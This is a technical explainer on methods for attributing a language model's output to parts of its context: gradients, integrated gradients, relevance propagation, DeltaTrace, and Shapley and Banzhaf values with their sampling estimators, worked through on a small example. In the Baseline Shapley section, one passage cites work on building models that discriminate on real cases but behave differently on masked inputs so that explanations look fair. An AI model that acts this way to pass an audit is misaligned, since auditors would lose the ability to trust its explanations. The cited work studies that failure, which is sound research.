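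The values 2, 2 and 4 are also the Shapley values of the three sentences, which measure what each adds to the score on average, over all orders in which they could join the context. This follows from a result of the game theorist Guillermo Owen, and *A Multilinear Sampling Algorithm to Estimate Shapley Values* (Okhrati and Lipani, 2020) builds its estimates on the same result. F is multilinear, meaning that it is a straight-line function of any one dial while the others stay fixed, so one can read a dial as the probability that its sentence is present, and F as the average score over random selections of sentences. The slope for a sentence is then its expected gain when each other sentence is present with probability t, and averaging this slope over t gives the Shapley value.

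The agreement breaks down when the formula is not multilinear, and neural networks are not multilinear in their embeddings. Replacing x_c with its square leaves all eight scores unchanged, since 0 and 1 are their own squares, so leave-one-out and the Shapley values don't change either. But the gradient at the full input becomes 0, 0 and 12, and integrated gradients gives 1.5, 1.5 and 5. Both gradient methods now depend on how F behaves at settings that match no actual text.

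Sundararajan and colleagues show the same disagreement between the two methods with min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers, as the inputs go from (0, 0) to (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives x₁ the full credit of 1 because x₁ is the smaller number all along the straight path. The Shapley value gives each input one half, because the minimum rises only when the second input is changed, and each input comes second in half of the orderings. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between the two answers somewhat subjective.

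### Does averaging help on reasoning text?

*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues, 2026) compares the plain gradient with integrated gradients on the reasoning that models write before answering mathematics problems. It divides this reasoning into steps of roughly one sentence each. It measures the influence of one step on a later one by adding up the probabilities of the later step's tokens and taking the norm of that sum's gradient with respect to the earlier step's embeddings.

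They then use these influences to shorten the reasoning. They start from the shortest opening portion that still leads to the right answer and drop steps with little influence. They keep a removal only if the model still answers correctly in at least four of five attempts and assigns the shortened text a reasonable probability. If the influences rank the steps well, few steps should remain.

On one set of problems, with a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the plain gradient left an average of 27.8% of the steps, gradient times input 29.2% and integrated gradients 26.1%. These differences are small compared with the spread around each average, which was about 14 percentage points. Nikankin and colleagues judged the gain too small to justify the extra computation and kept the plain gradient.

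This result is limited evidence because the experiment used only five points on the path, far fewer than Sundararajan and colleagues recommend, and because removing steps in random order already got down to 30.0%, which left little room for any ranking to stand out. Still, in a separate comparison of six language models on two tasks, with 20 points on the path, integrated gradients clearly outperformed gradient times input in only one of twelve cases. Completeness may justify the extra computation when the values have to add up, but there is little evidence so far that the averaging helps much with ranking tokens in long texts.

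### Choosing what to differentiate

*Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the plain gradient but changes the number being differentiated. Let y be the vector that the model's final matrix turns into logits. The derivative of y with respect to a token's embedding is a matrix, the Jacobian J, and computing all of it would take one backward pass for each entry of y. Liu and colleagues instead pick a direction v, differentiate the single number v · y, and use the norm ‖vᵀJ‖ as the token's value. One backward pass gives this value for every token in the context.

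Semantic Scope takes v from the target token's row in the final matrix, so v · y is that token's logit. Using the logit avoids the flattening that softmax causes at high confidence, but a context token that raises every logit by the same amount gets a high value even though it changes no probability. In one example, Llama-3.2 completed a description of a person with "liberal" or "conservative". "Columbia" strongly influenced the former and "the South" the latter.

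Fisher Scope measures how tokens affect the full distribution over next tokens. Liu and colleagues use second-order information about the softmax, which has a simple formula, to find the direction in which a small change in y would alter the distribution most. They need second-order information because the amount of change in the distribution is at its minimum, zero, at the original input, so its gradient there is zero for every token. Fisher Scope is useful when many continuations are acceptable. For example, when a line of Dante allows several English phrasings, explaining any one candidate word would be arbitrary, so Fisher Scope traces the whole set of candidates to the Italian phrase they translate.

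Temperature Scope takes v to be the direction of y itself, so v · y is the length of y. Lengthening y multiplies all logits by the same factor, which makes the distribution more peaked. The value therefore reflects how strongly a token controls the model's confidence. Liu and colleagues used it on number sequences from a chaotic system, where the influential parts of the history resembled the pattern just before the prediction.

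These values are all norms, so they have no sign, and they describe the network only very close to the input. With the dials in the library example, each value would still be zero for both copies of the fact. Liu and colleagues also warn that the earliest tokens can get inflated values, because transformers tend to attend heavily to them whatever they contain.

### Adding curvature

A token can have a large effect even when the slope is zero, and one remedy is to look at how the slope changes. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) does this with the Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives of the target token's log-probability. For a text of 512 tokens with 4,096 numbers per embedding, this matrix would have more than four trillion entries, so HETA avoids building it. Instead, it multiplies the Hessian by random vectors of 1s and −1s, which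 requires only further passes through the model, and estimates the curvature at each token from the size of the results.

Curvature is one of three ingredients. The value of token i is

Mᵢ · (β Sᵢ + γ Iᵢ)

where Sᵢ is the curvature. Iᵢ is the change in the model's next-token distribution when token i is masked, as measured by KL divergence, a standard gauge of how far apart two distributions are. Mᵢ traces attention through the layers to estimate how much of the information reaching the target position came from token i. Pramanik and colleagues set both β and γ to 0.5. The masking term makes HETA partly a removal method, and the sum mixes curvature with nats, so a HETA value has no unit and is useful mainly for ranking.

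Second derivatives improve the estimate where the function bends at the input itself, but they can't detect a bend further away, which is the usual situation in saturation. This weakens the argument for using curvature. Pramanik and colleagues illustrate the vanishing slope with the function log(1 + eᶻ) at very negative z. At z = −10, the slope and curvature are both about 0.00005. Moving to z = 5 raises the function by about 5, but an estimate that uses both slope and curvature predicts a rise of only about 0.006.

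HETA also leaves out the part of the Hessian that would reveal repeated facts. In the library example, the second derivative with respect to the dials of both a and b is −8 at the full input, which clearly indicates that the two can replace each other. But Sᵢ uses only second derivatives within one token's own embedding, and with the dials these are all zero. The other term is also zero, because masking either copy alone changes nothing. HETA would therefore give both copies a value of zero, as leave-one-out does.

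### Passing relevance back through the layers

Another family of methods replaces the derivative with rules for dividing credit among inputs. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output's score and divides it among the numbers that produced it, then divides each share among the numbers one layer further back, until it reaches the embeddings. If a unit sums contributions of 6 and 2 from two inputs and has 4 points of relevance to pass back, the inputs get 3 and 1.

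Transformers need extra rules because attention multiplies weights by vectors, and both depend on the input. AttnLRP (Achtibat et al., 2024) splits the relevance of each such product equally between its two factors and adds a rule for softmax. One backward pass then assigns relevance to all tokens.

AttnLRP is worse at identifying the input tokens behind an answer when the model reasons at length first, and better rules don't solve this. In *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked a Qwen model to find several facts scattered through a long text, either answering at once or reasoning first. They then used AttnLRP to explain the final answer. When the model answered at once, 26% of the tokens known to contain the needed facts ranked in the top tenth of input tokens by relevance. With reasoning, the figure fell to 9%, because most of the relevance went to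 the reasoning, where the model could find its answer. Removal has the same problem when a response repeats a birth year before using it to work out an age.

FlashTrace, the method that Pan and colleagues propose, follows the credit further back. It uses no gradients. In each layer, it takes the vector that a source token contributes to a target position through attention, and computes how much smaller the target's vector would be without it:

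proximity(z, y) = max(0, ‖y‖ − ‖y − z‖)

Here z is the contribution, y is the target's vector, and the norm is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. If y is (3, 1) and z is (2, 0), subtracting z lowers the norm from 4 to 2, so the proximity is 2. If z is (−2, 0), subtracting it raises the norm to 6, and the proximity is 0. FlashTrace therefore can't show that a token opposes the response. Its values also describe vectors inside the model and don't convert to nats.

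FlashTrace explains many output tokens at once by adding up their vectors and treating the sum as a single target. This is fast because a source token contributes the same vector to every target position, scaled by a different attention weight, so it is enough to add up the weights. However, contributions that point in opposite directions at different positions may cancel before FlashTrace measures them.

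The next hop takes the reasoning tokens as the target, weighted by the importance they received in the previous hop. Suppose the first hop assigns 10% of the importance to the input and 90% to the reasoning. If the second hop traces 40% of that 90% back to the input, the input gains 36 percentage points, for a total of 46%. Pan and colleagues used one such extra hop in their main experiments.

### Secant slopes between two runs

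DeltaTrace, from Liang and colleagues, again uses slopes, but measures them over the full distance between the original context and a version that masks all the tokens under study. The score covers both the reasoning and the answer, so a token gets credit for its effect on either.

Ordinary backpropagation uses the slope at the original value (the tangent). DeltaTrace uses the slope of the straight line between the values from the two runs (the secant). For example, when a falls from 3 to 0, a² falls by 9. The tangent slope at 3 is 6, which gives an estimated fall of 6 × 3 = 18, twice the true amount. The secant slope is (9 − 0)/(3 − 0) = 3, which gives the exact fall of 3 × 3 = 9.

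Products need a rule for dividing the change between two factors. Suppose masking the context lowers an attention weight from 0.6 to 0.2 and the value it multiplies from 2 to 1. The product falls from 1.2 to 0.2, a change of 1. DeltaTrace multiplies the change in each factor by the average of the other factor over the two runs:

- the weight accounts for 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6
- the value accounts for 0.4 × 1 = 0.4

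The two shares add up to 1. Tangent slopes would give 0.8 and 0.6, a total of 1.4, because they count the joint part of the change twice. DeltaTrace has similar rules for softmax and normalization. It chains them backwards through the network and multiplies the resulting slopes by the change in each embedding. The results are signed values in nats that add up to the measured difference in score.

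In the library example, with all dials at 0 in the masked run, the first bracket of F rises from 0 to 1 and the second from 2 to 8. The first bracket's share is 1 × 5 = 5, split equally between a and b, and the question's share is 6 × 0.5 = 3. The values for a, b and the question are therefore 2.5, 2.5 and 3. Integrated gradients gives 2, 2 and 4, which also add up to 8.

The shares can therefore add up to the correct total without this being evidence that each share is right. Liang and colleagues measure the effect of masking all the tokens together, and the rules alone determine each token's share. The question's share is 3, only half the loss from deleting it.

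The division can also depend on how a network carries out its computation. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this objection against LRP and DeepLIFT, an older method that also compares two runs, and it applies to DeltaTrace's rules too. They describe two small networks that give the same output for every input:

- ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))
- ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

When the inputs go from (0, 0) to (3, 1), both outputs rise from 0 to 1. In the upper network, the sum inside the outer ReLU goes from −1 to 1, so the secant slope is one half and the inputs' attributions are 1.5 and −0.5. In the lower network, the sum goes from 0 to 1, so the slope is 1 and the attributions are 2 and −1. Integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks because it depends only on the function, not on the steps that compute it.

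## The Shapley value as a rule for sharing credit

Integrated gradients, DeltaTrace and Progressive Inference all divide the full 8 nats of the library example among its three sentences, but in different shares. In the early 1950s, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley looked for a fair way to divide what a group of players earns by cooperating. He listed conditions that a fair division should meet and proved that only one rule meets them all. To apply his rule to text, we treat the pieces of the context as the players and F(S) as the earnings of the group S.

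### An average over orders

Suppose the pieces join an empty context one at a time. Each piece receives its marginal contribution, which is the change in the score when it joins. The Shapley value of piece i is its average marginal contribution over all n! orders of the n pieces:

φ(i) = (1/n!) Σ [F(P and i) − F(P)]

The sum runs over the orders, and P is the set of pieces that come before i in each order. The library example has six orders:

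| Order | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| a, c, b | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| b, a, c | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| b, c, a | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| c, a, b | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| c, b, a | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| average | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Every row adds up to 8 because every order starts with the empty context and ends with the full one, so the averages also add up to 8.

Many orders repeat the same comparison, since a marginal contribution depends on which pieces came before and not on how they were arranged. If S contains s pieces, there are s! ways to arrange them before i and (n − s − 1)! ways to arrange the rest after it. Grouping the orders by S gives the second form of the formula, a weighted sum over all sets S that leave out i:

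φ(i) = Σ [s! (n − s − 1)! / n!] · [F(S and i) − F(S)]

With three pieces, the weight is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 when it holds one piece and 1/3 when it holds two. For sentence a, the formula gives 2/3 + 0 + 8/6 + 0 = 2, as before. The formula requires a score for every possible selection. That is 8 scores for three pieces but more than a million for 20, so methods for longer contexts estimate the values from a sample.

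The methods described so far score the example as follows:

| Method | a | b | c | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Gradient at the full input | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Linear surrogate, all eight selections | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 9.5 |
| Progressive Inference, order a, b, c | 2 | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| DeltaTrace | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 8 |
| Integrated gradients | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Shapley value | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |

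Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, explain intuitively how the Shapley value and integrated gradients are related. If we split each input into many small steps and treat every step as a separate player, all inputs rise at nearly the same rate when the steps are added in a random order, so the Shapley values of the steps approach integrated gradients. Without the splitting, the two methods can differ, as they do for min(x₁, x₂).

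### Four axioms, one rule

Shapley's conditions, or axioms, are:

- Efficiency: the values add up to the score of the full context minus the score of the empty one.
- Symmetry: two pieces that make the same difference to every selection of the others get equal values.
- Null player: a piece that never changes the score, whatever else is present, gets zero.
- Additivity: if a score is the sum of two scores, each piece's value is the sum of its values for the two.

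Sarpong and Commey sketch the proof that only one rule satisfies all four, and the library example is small enough to follow it through. Multiplying out the formula with dials gives

F = 2xₐ + 2x_b − 2xₐx_b + 6xₐx_c + 6x_bx_c − 6xₐx_bx_c

Each term contributes a fixed amount if all its pieces are present and nothing otherwise. In the term 6xₐx_c, sentence b is a null player and gets zero. Sentences a and c play identical roles, so symmetry and efficiency give them 3 each. The same reasoning settles every other term, and additivity then requires us to add up the shares:

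| Term | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 for a | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 for b | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| −2 for a and b | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 6 for a and c | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 6 for b and c | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| −6 for all three | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| sum | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Any score on any set of pieces breaks up into such terms, so the axioms leave no room for a second rule.

If we drop any one axiom, rules other than the Shapley value become possible. Without symmetry, we could use a single fixed order, as Progressive Inference does. Sundararajan and Najmi use a fixed order to refute the claim in the original SHAP paper that the symmetry axiom is redundant. Without the null player axiom, we could split the total equally among all pieces, and an irrelevant fourth sentence would get 2 nats. Without additivity, we could split the total equally among the pieces that are not null players, which gives each library sentence 2.67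 nats. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues construct this last rule in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) to show how much depends on additivity, which they consider the hardest axiom to justify.

Additivity is easier to defend for language models than for many other uses. Since the score is a sum over response tokens, additivity means that a sentence's value for the whole response equals the sum of its values for each token. Adding up its values for the tokens in one clause of the response therefore gives the same result as scoring that clause directly. This argument works for log-probabilities but not for probabilities, which multiply.

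### Must the credit add up?

Efficiency is a natural requirement when players divide money, because the money exists and someone will receive it, but the 8 nats don't have to be divided at all. Sundararajan and Najmi treat efficiency as part of what attribution means, since the aim is to account for the whole difference between two outputs. But the fact alone contributes only 2 of the 8 nats, and the question alone contributes none. The other 6 arise only when both are present, and splitting them equally is a convention, because nothing in the model's behaviour determines how to split them.

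Kumar and colleagues argue that people don't explain events this way. In an example they take from the philosopher Peter Lipton, a beetle grows long wings if it lives at a certain temperature and has at least one of two mutations. If a beetle has both mutations, neither was necessary, and Lipton's argument favours the temperature as the explanation. The Shapley values are 2/3 for the temperature and 1/6 for each mutation. Leave-one-out gives the temperature all the credit, which fits Lipton's preference better. However, it would still give the mutations no credit if someone asked why this beetle differs from one that has neither.

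The Banzhaf value shows what is lost without efficiency. It averages the same marginal contributions but weights every set S equally:

β(i) = (1/2ⁿ⁻¹) Σ [F(S and i) − F(S)]

In the library example, the Banzhaf values are 2.5, 2.5 and 4.5. These are also the weights of the linear surrogate, because a least-squares fit that treats all selections equally always produces Banzhaf values. They add up to 9.5, although the total gain is only 8. The question accounts for half of the gain by its Shapley value but 56% by its Banzhaf value, and the three Banzhaf shares add up to 119%. Scaling the Banzhaf values to add up to 8 breaks additivity, because each score needs its own scaling factor.

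Ranking the pieces doesn't require a correct total. Both rules rank the question first and the two copies equally, and *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) notes that their rankings are often similar for models built from decision trees. Efficiency therefore matters for reporting shares, but much less for deciding which sentences to read first.

### Should duplicates split their credit?

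Symmetry seems hard to dispute, since any reason to favour sentence a would apply equally to b. But the total credit for the repeated fact also depends on the number of copies. If the context contains only a and c, their Shapley values are 5 and 3. Adding b doesn't change the answer, yet it lowers the fact's total credit from 5 to 4 and raises the question's from 3 to 4. With three copies, the fact gets 3.5 in total and the question 4.5. The question's credit rises because it gets none only when it joins before every copy of the fact, and each added copy makes that less likely.

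Kumar and colleagues derive the same effect for a model whose data contain one variable twice. They warn that two fairness audits of effectively the same model could disagree if only one of them counted a stand-in for a sensitive attribute as a separate input. Three remedies are available:

- The Owen value, which Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensions of Power*, compare with other rules, takes groups as given and applies Shapley's rule first between groups and then within them. With a and b in one group, the values are 2.5, 2.5 and 3, so the fact keeps its 5 nats.
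- *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) drops symmetry and averages over selected orders. If b is a copy of a, we can require a to come first. The three remaining orders give 4, 0 and 4, so the original gets all the credit for the fact, although the copy still raises the question's share.
- The Banzhaf value satisfies a weaker condition that *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021) calls 2-efficiency: when two pieces merge into one, the merged piece gets the sum of their values. The fact therefore has 5 nats with one copy or two, but a third copy lowers its total to 3.75.

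The Owen value gives the most sensible answer here, but someone has to find the duplicates before computing it.

### The answer depends on what "absent" means

Shapley's theorem singles out one rule for a given F, but it gives no basis for choosing F. Sundararajan and Najmi list many published methods whose outputs are all called Shapley values but differ greatly. They conclude that the uniqueness theorem is meaningless as a justification for any of them. The library example has the same ambiguity. If the user's question always stays in the context, as in ContextCite, a and b share the 8 nats and get 4 each instead of 2.

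One way to handle an absent input is to average the model's output over the values that input usually has, given the inputs that are present. Sundararajan and Najmi show that an input can then earn credit even if the model ignores it. In their example, the model returns y² and ignores x. In the data, y is almost always 1 or 2, and x is 5 only in the rare cases where y is also 5. When both are 5, the output is 25, about 22.5 above average. Knowing x is enough to infer y, so x and y each get half the credit, about 11.25. The same problem arises in text if a second model fills in the removed words, because a word can earn credit for making other words easy to guess.

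Replacing absent inputs with fixed reference values avoids this. Sundararajan and Najmi call the result Baseline Shapley and prove that it is the only method that meets a longer list of axioms. Some of these axioms concern units and increasing quantities and have no obvious meaning for words. Baseline Shapley also requires the model to process unnatural mixtures of the real input and the reference. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Slack and colleagues, who exploited this by building models that discriminate on real cases but behave differently on the mixtures, so that the explanations look fair.

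The best approach is to choose the reference deliberately and report it as part of the result. *Shapley in Context* (Chen and Guo, 2026) does this for FinBERT, a model that rates the tone of financial text from −1 to 1. The paper compares a sentence about a company's strong quarterly earnings with a neutral one about an annual financial statement. FinBERT scores them 0.94 and −0.04. Of the 0.98 difference, "strong" gets 0.95, "earnings" 0.05 and "for this quarter" −0.02. These values explain why the model scores the first sentence higher than that particular neutral one. A different reference would give different values, and both sets could be correct.

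### Averaging over fragments

Most selections of words from a text are not sentences anyone would write. Shapley's formula gives every size of S the same total weight, so in a text of 20 words, a quarter of the weight for each word goes to fragments with at most four other words. The Banzhaf value gives these fragments only about 1% of the weight, because it weights all selections equally and most of them contain roughly half of the words.

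*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) argues that the analogy with game theory fails because any group of players can form a coalition, but some sets of inputs should not count when we explain a prediction. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that even exact Shapley values can rank an irrelevant input above a relevant one. An input is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of inputs that guarantees the prediction. An input outside every such set can still change the output when added to some selections of other inputs, and the Shapley value averages over those selections too.

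Using whole sentences as pieces reduces the problem, and Chen and Guo's replacement phrases leave most mixtures readable, if clumsy. The objection still holds for single words, because there is little reason to think that the model's output for a three-word fragment reflects how it handles the full paragraph.

### A share is not an effect

Sentence a has a Shapley value of 2, but deleting it changes nothing. Naudot and colleagues prove that a Shapley value has the same sign as the effect of removal if every added piece strictly raises the score. The library example fails this condition because the second copy adds nothing. When added pieces can also lower the score, a Shapley value of zero does not show that a piece has no effect. In one of their examples, the score is 1 if the first of three pieces is present alone or the other two are present without it, and 0 otherwise. All three Shapley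 values are zero, although removing the first piece from the full set raises the score from 0 to 1.

Kumar and colleagues add that people can't tell from a large positive value what to change. For example, if a model returns 2 − (x − 1)², where x has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the average score is 0. Someone with x = 1 scores 2, so the input gets a Shapley value of 2. Any change to x would lower that score, although the positive value might suggest raising x further.

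This objection can be partly answered for prompts. Each marginal contribution compares the model's outputs on two texts it can actually be given, so it is a real causal effect. But the Shapley value averages many such effects and need not equal any one of them, so it can't replace measuring the effect of a particular deletion.

### What one number per token hides

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" from a film review. Methods that give each word one number assign positive values to both "never" and "fails", although "fails" is not positive by itself. The positive meaning comes from the two words together, and masking "never" alone turns the model's rating negative.

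An interaction measures this joint effect. For pieces i and j and a set S that contains neither, it is

F(S, i and j) − F(S and i) − F(S and j) + F(S)

This is the gain from adding both pieces minus the gains from adding each alone. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) gives general formulas for averaging this difference over S. With three pieces, S is either empty or contains the third piece, and the Shapley and Banzhaf versions both weight these two cases equally.

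| Pair | Third piece absent | Third piece present | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 2 − 2 − 2 + 0 = −2 | 8 − 8 − 8 + 0 = −8 | −5 |
| a and c | 8 − 2 − 0 + 0 = 6 | 8 − 2 − 8 + 2 = 0 | 3 |

The negative interaction shows that a and b can replace each other, and the positive one shows that a and c need each other. The values 2, 2 and 4 show neither relationship. But the pairwise averages don't show that sentence a stops helping the question once b is present. Describing this takes a term for all three sentences, the −6 in the expansion above.

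Kang and colleagues tested whether such terms matter in practice, using film reviews and questions about longer texts. On large inputs, a surrogate that included interactions reproduced the models' outputs under random masking up to 20% better than methods with one number per piece. Interactions help with phrases like "never fails", but there are soon too many possible pairs and triples to read, so an explanation has to select a few.

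### When the output is random

The axioms assume that F(S) is a fixed number. But a chatbot usually picks its words at random according to the model's probabilities, so two runs on the same prompt can give different answers. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, study whether the axioms still hold when the score comes from such answers. They generate an answer for each selection of pieces and score it by how similar its meaning is to that of the answer to the full prompt.

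Efficiency is the first axiom to fail when repeated runs give different scores. In the order a, b, c, the score F(a) is used twice, once to compute the gain from adding a and once as the starting point for adding b. The two terms cancel if they use the same number, but if one run gives 2.3 and another gives 1.8, the total is off by half a nat. Symmetry and the null player axiom still hold conditionally. Two pieces get equal values, for instance, if their measured effects are equal in every comparison. With random answers, even exact duplicates will rarely have equal measured effects, so this guarantee is of little practical use.

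Naudot and colleagues restore all three axioms by storing the first result for each selection and reusing it, so each selection needs only one run. However, the explanation then makes the model look more predictable than it is, and an unusual answer is reused wherever its selection appears. Averaging several answers per selection reduces the noise, but efficiency still fails if each comparison draws new answers. Storing the average and reusing it solves both problems but requires several runs per selection.

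None of this affects the library example, where F is the log-probability of a fixed response and involves no random draws.

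## Estimating Shapley values from a sample of subsets

A context of n pieces has 2ⁿ subsets, or about 10³⁰ for a hundred pieces. If we can only run the model and record its scores, computing exact Shapley values requires running it on every subset. Each subset's score has a nonzero weight in the formula, so a single missing score could change the answer.

Knowing the model's equations doesn't generally make exact Shapley values easy to compute. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) proved that exact computation is #P-hard for logistic regression and for neural networks with sigmoid activations, even when the inputs are statistically independent. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting every solution of a large logic puzzle, for which nobody knows a fast algorithm. Linear regression and decision trees do allow fast exact computation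 when the inputs are independent. The proof handles an absent input by averaging over its possible values, so it doesn't directly cover deleting text from a prompt. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) emphasizes that the difficulty depends on the version of the Shapley value as well as on the model and the data.

### Permutation sampling

The simplest estimator averages over a random sample of orders instead of all n! of them:

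1. Shuffle the pieces into a random order.
2. Start from an empty context and add the pieces one at a time, scoring the fixed response after each addition.
3. Credit each piece with the change in score when it joined.
4. Repeat for m orders and average each piece's credits.

Each order takes about n evaluations and gives one marginal contribution for every piece. Suppose we draw two orders for the library example, first a, b, c and then c, a, b. The credits for a, b and c are 2, 0 and 6 in the first order and 8, 0 and 0 in the second. They average to 5, 0 and 3, while the exact values are 2, 2 and 4. The estimates still add up to 8, so we can't tell from a correct total whether the sample is large enough.

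Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues (2013), in *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation*, work out a sufficient number of orders from Hoeffding's inequality. This inequality limits how far the average of m independent draws can stray from the true mean when every draw lies in an interval of width r:

P(|estimate − φ| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2mε² / r²)

To keep the probability of an error of ε or more below δ, we set the right-hand side to at most δ and solve for m:

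m ≥ r² · ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

In the library example, marginal contributions range from 0 to 8 nats, so r is 8. For an error under 0.5 nats with 95% confidence, the formula gives 64 × 3.69 / 0.5, or 473 orders after rounding up. A context of 100 tokens would then take about 47,000 evaluations. Halving the permitted error quadruples both numbers, as does doubling r. We would need to set r to 16 if we knew only that the score stays within a range of 8 nats, because a piece could then lower the score by up to 8 nats as well as raise it by up to 8.

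The same orders can be used for every token, as Maleki and colleagues point out, but the 95% probability applies to each token separately. With 100 tokens, up to five estimates could be expected to fall outside the error margin. *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (2019) limits the probability that any estimate does so by adding up the probabilities of error for all the pieces. For 100 tokens, δ is replaced with δ/100, which raises the number of orders needed to 1,062.

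These are worst-case numbers, valid for any distribution of marginal contributions within the interval. The contributions of sentence a have a variance of 8, and treating their average as normally distributed suggests that about 123 orders would be enough. Maleki and colleagues reject this as a guarantee because the normal approximation has an unknown error in a finite sample. Their bound for a known variance uses Chebyshev's inequality, which doesn't need that approximation, but it would require 640 orders here, more than Hoeffding's bound. In practice, the spread of the credits in a few dozen orders is a better guide than any of these bounds.

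*Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compares estimated Shapley values with exact ones in simulated economies where four language-model agents act over five time steps. It assigns a value to each of the agents' 20 actions and reports that with 1,000 samples, the cosine similarity between the estimated and exact values typically exceeded 0.99. Cosine similarity compares the overall pattern of the values, so small values can be far off without lowering it much.

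The first tokens in different orders often form the same selection, so storing each selection's score avoids running the model on it again. The first s tokens of a random order form a given selection with probability 1/C(n, s), where C(n, s) is the number of selections of size s, so very small and nearly complete selections recur most. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) calculates how the chance of needing a new evaluation falls as more orders are sampled. In *CaSh*, Tang, Mao and colleagues (2026) found that nearly 15% of evaluations in their permutation sampling experiments were repeats. Their cache stores scores only for small and large selections, to save memory, and it reduced total computation time by 8% to 29% across several sampling methods without adding any error.

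Caching avoids a smaller share of evaluations on long contexts. With 473 orders of 100 tokens, fewer than 2% of the evaluations would be repeats, not counting those of the empty and full contexts. Almost all the repeats would be of subsets that contain only one token or are missing only one.

### Shapley values from a regression

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced KernelSHAP, which fits a linear surrogate whose coefficients are the Shapley values. The coefficients x₁ to xₙ minimise

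Σ w(s) · (F(S) − sum of xᵢ for the pieces i in S)²

w(s) = 1 / [C(n, s) · s · (n − s)]

The outer sum runs over all selections S except the empty and full ones, and s is the number of pieces in S. The weight would be infinite for the empty and full selections, so the fit must match their scores exactly. The coefficients must therefore add up to the score of the full context.

With three pieces, all six remaining selections have the same weight, 1/6. The ordinary least-squares fit to the library example also weighted all selections equally, and gave 2.5, 2.5 and 4.5. Requiring the fit to match the scores of the empty and full contexts exactly changes the result to 2, 2 and 4. With more than three pieces, the weights are no longer all equal, so they affect the result too.

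KernelSHAP solves this regression on a random sample of selections, drawing each with probability proportional to its weight. With 20 pieces, it draws selections of one piece more than five times as often as selections of ten.

The regression makes better use of each run than permutation sampling, because every score helps determine all n coefficients. In a sampled order, a score affects only the credits of the piece just added and the piece added next. Lundberg and Lee tested the regression on two decision trees, one that used all 10 of its inputs and one that used 3 of 100, with 200 repetitions at each sample size. KernelSHAP was more accurate than an older sampling method with the same number of evaluations, especially with a Lasso penalty. But the older method drew separate samples for each input, so KernelSHAP's advantage is probably smaller over permutation sampling that uses each order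 for all inputs.

*Shapley Values* (2025), a paper on sampling, notes that if the score is exactly additive, KernelSHAP recovers the values once the sample contains enough different subsets to determine every coefficient. This doesn't explain KernelSHAP's advantage, because a single random order also gives exact values for an additive score. Each piece adds the same amount whenever it joins.

Pairing improves the estimates considerably. For every selection in the sample, one also scores its complement, which contains exactly the other pieces. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, explain why this works. In the Shapley value of a piece, the scores of a selection and its complement have weights of equal size and opposite sign, so only their difference matters. For sentence a in the library example, the value is

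φ(a) = [F(a, b, c) − F(none)]/3 + [F(a) − F(b, c)]/3 + [F(a, b) − F(c)]/6 + [F(a, c) − F(b)]/6

This is 8/3 − 6/3 + 2/6 + 6/6 = 2. Raising both scores in a pair by the same amount wouldn't change the result, so pairing keeps such shared changes from adding noise to the estimate.

### Estimators with guarantees

KernelSHAP's sampling probabilities are a heuristic choice. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024) replaces them with probabilities based on leverage scores, which measure how much information each row of a regression adds to the others. Computing leverage scores for 2ⁿ rows would normally be impossible, but the paper proves that the leverage score of a selection of size s is 1/C(n, s). Its estimator, Leverage SHAP, picks a size from 1 to n − 1 uniformly at random and then a random selection of that size, which matches how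 the Shapley formula weights the sizes.

Leverage SHAP needs a number of evaluations that grows roughly with n · log n for a given accuracy of the fit. The resulting error in the Shapley values also depends on how well a linear model can describe the score:

(squared error) ≤ ε · γ · (squared length of the true list of values)

Here ε falls as the number of evaluations rises, and γ is the error left by the best linear fit, relative to the variation the fit explains. For an additive score, γ is 0. In the library example, it is 5.25 because the repeated fact and the question interact strongly. The guarantee is therefore weakest for contexts with much repetition or many pieces that depend on each other, and in the paper's experiments accuracy fell as γ rose.

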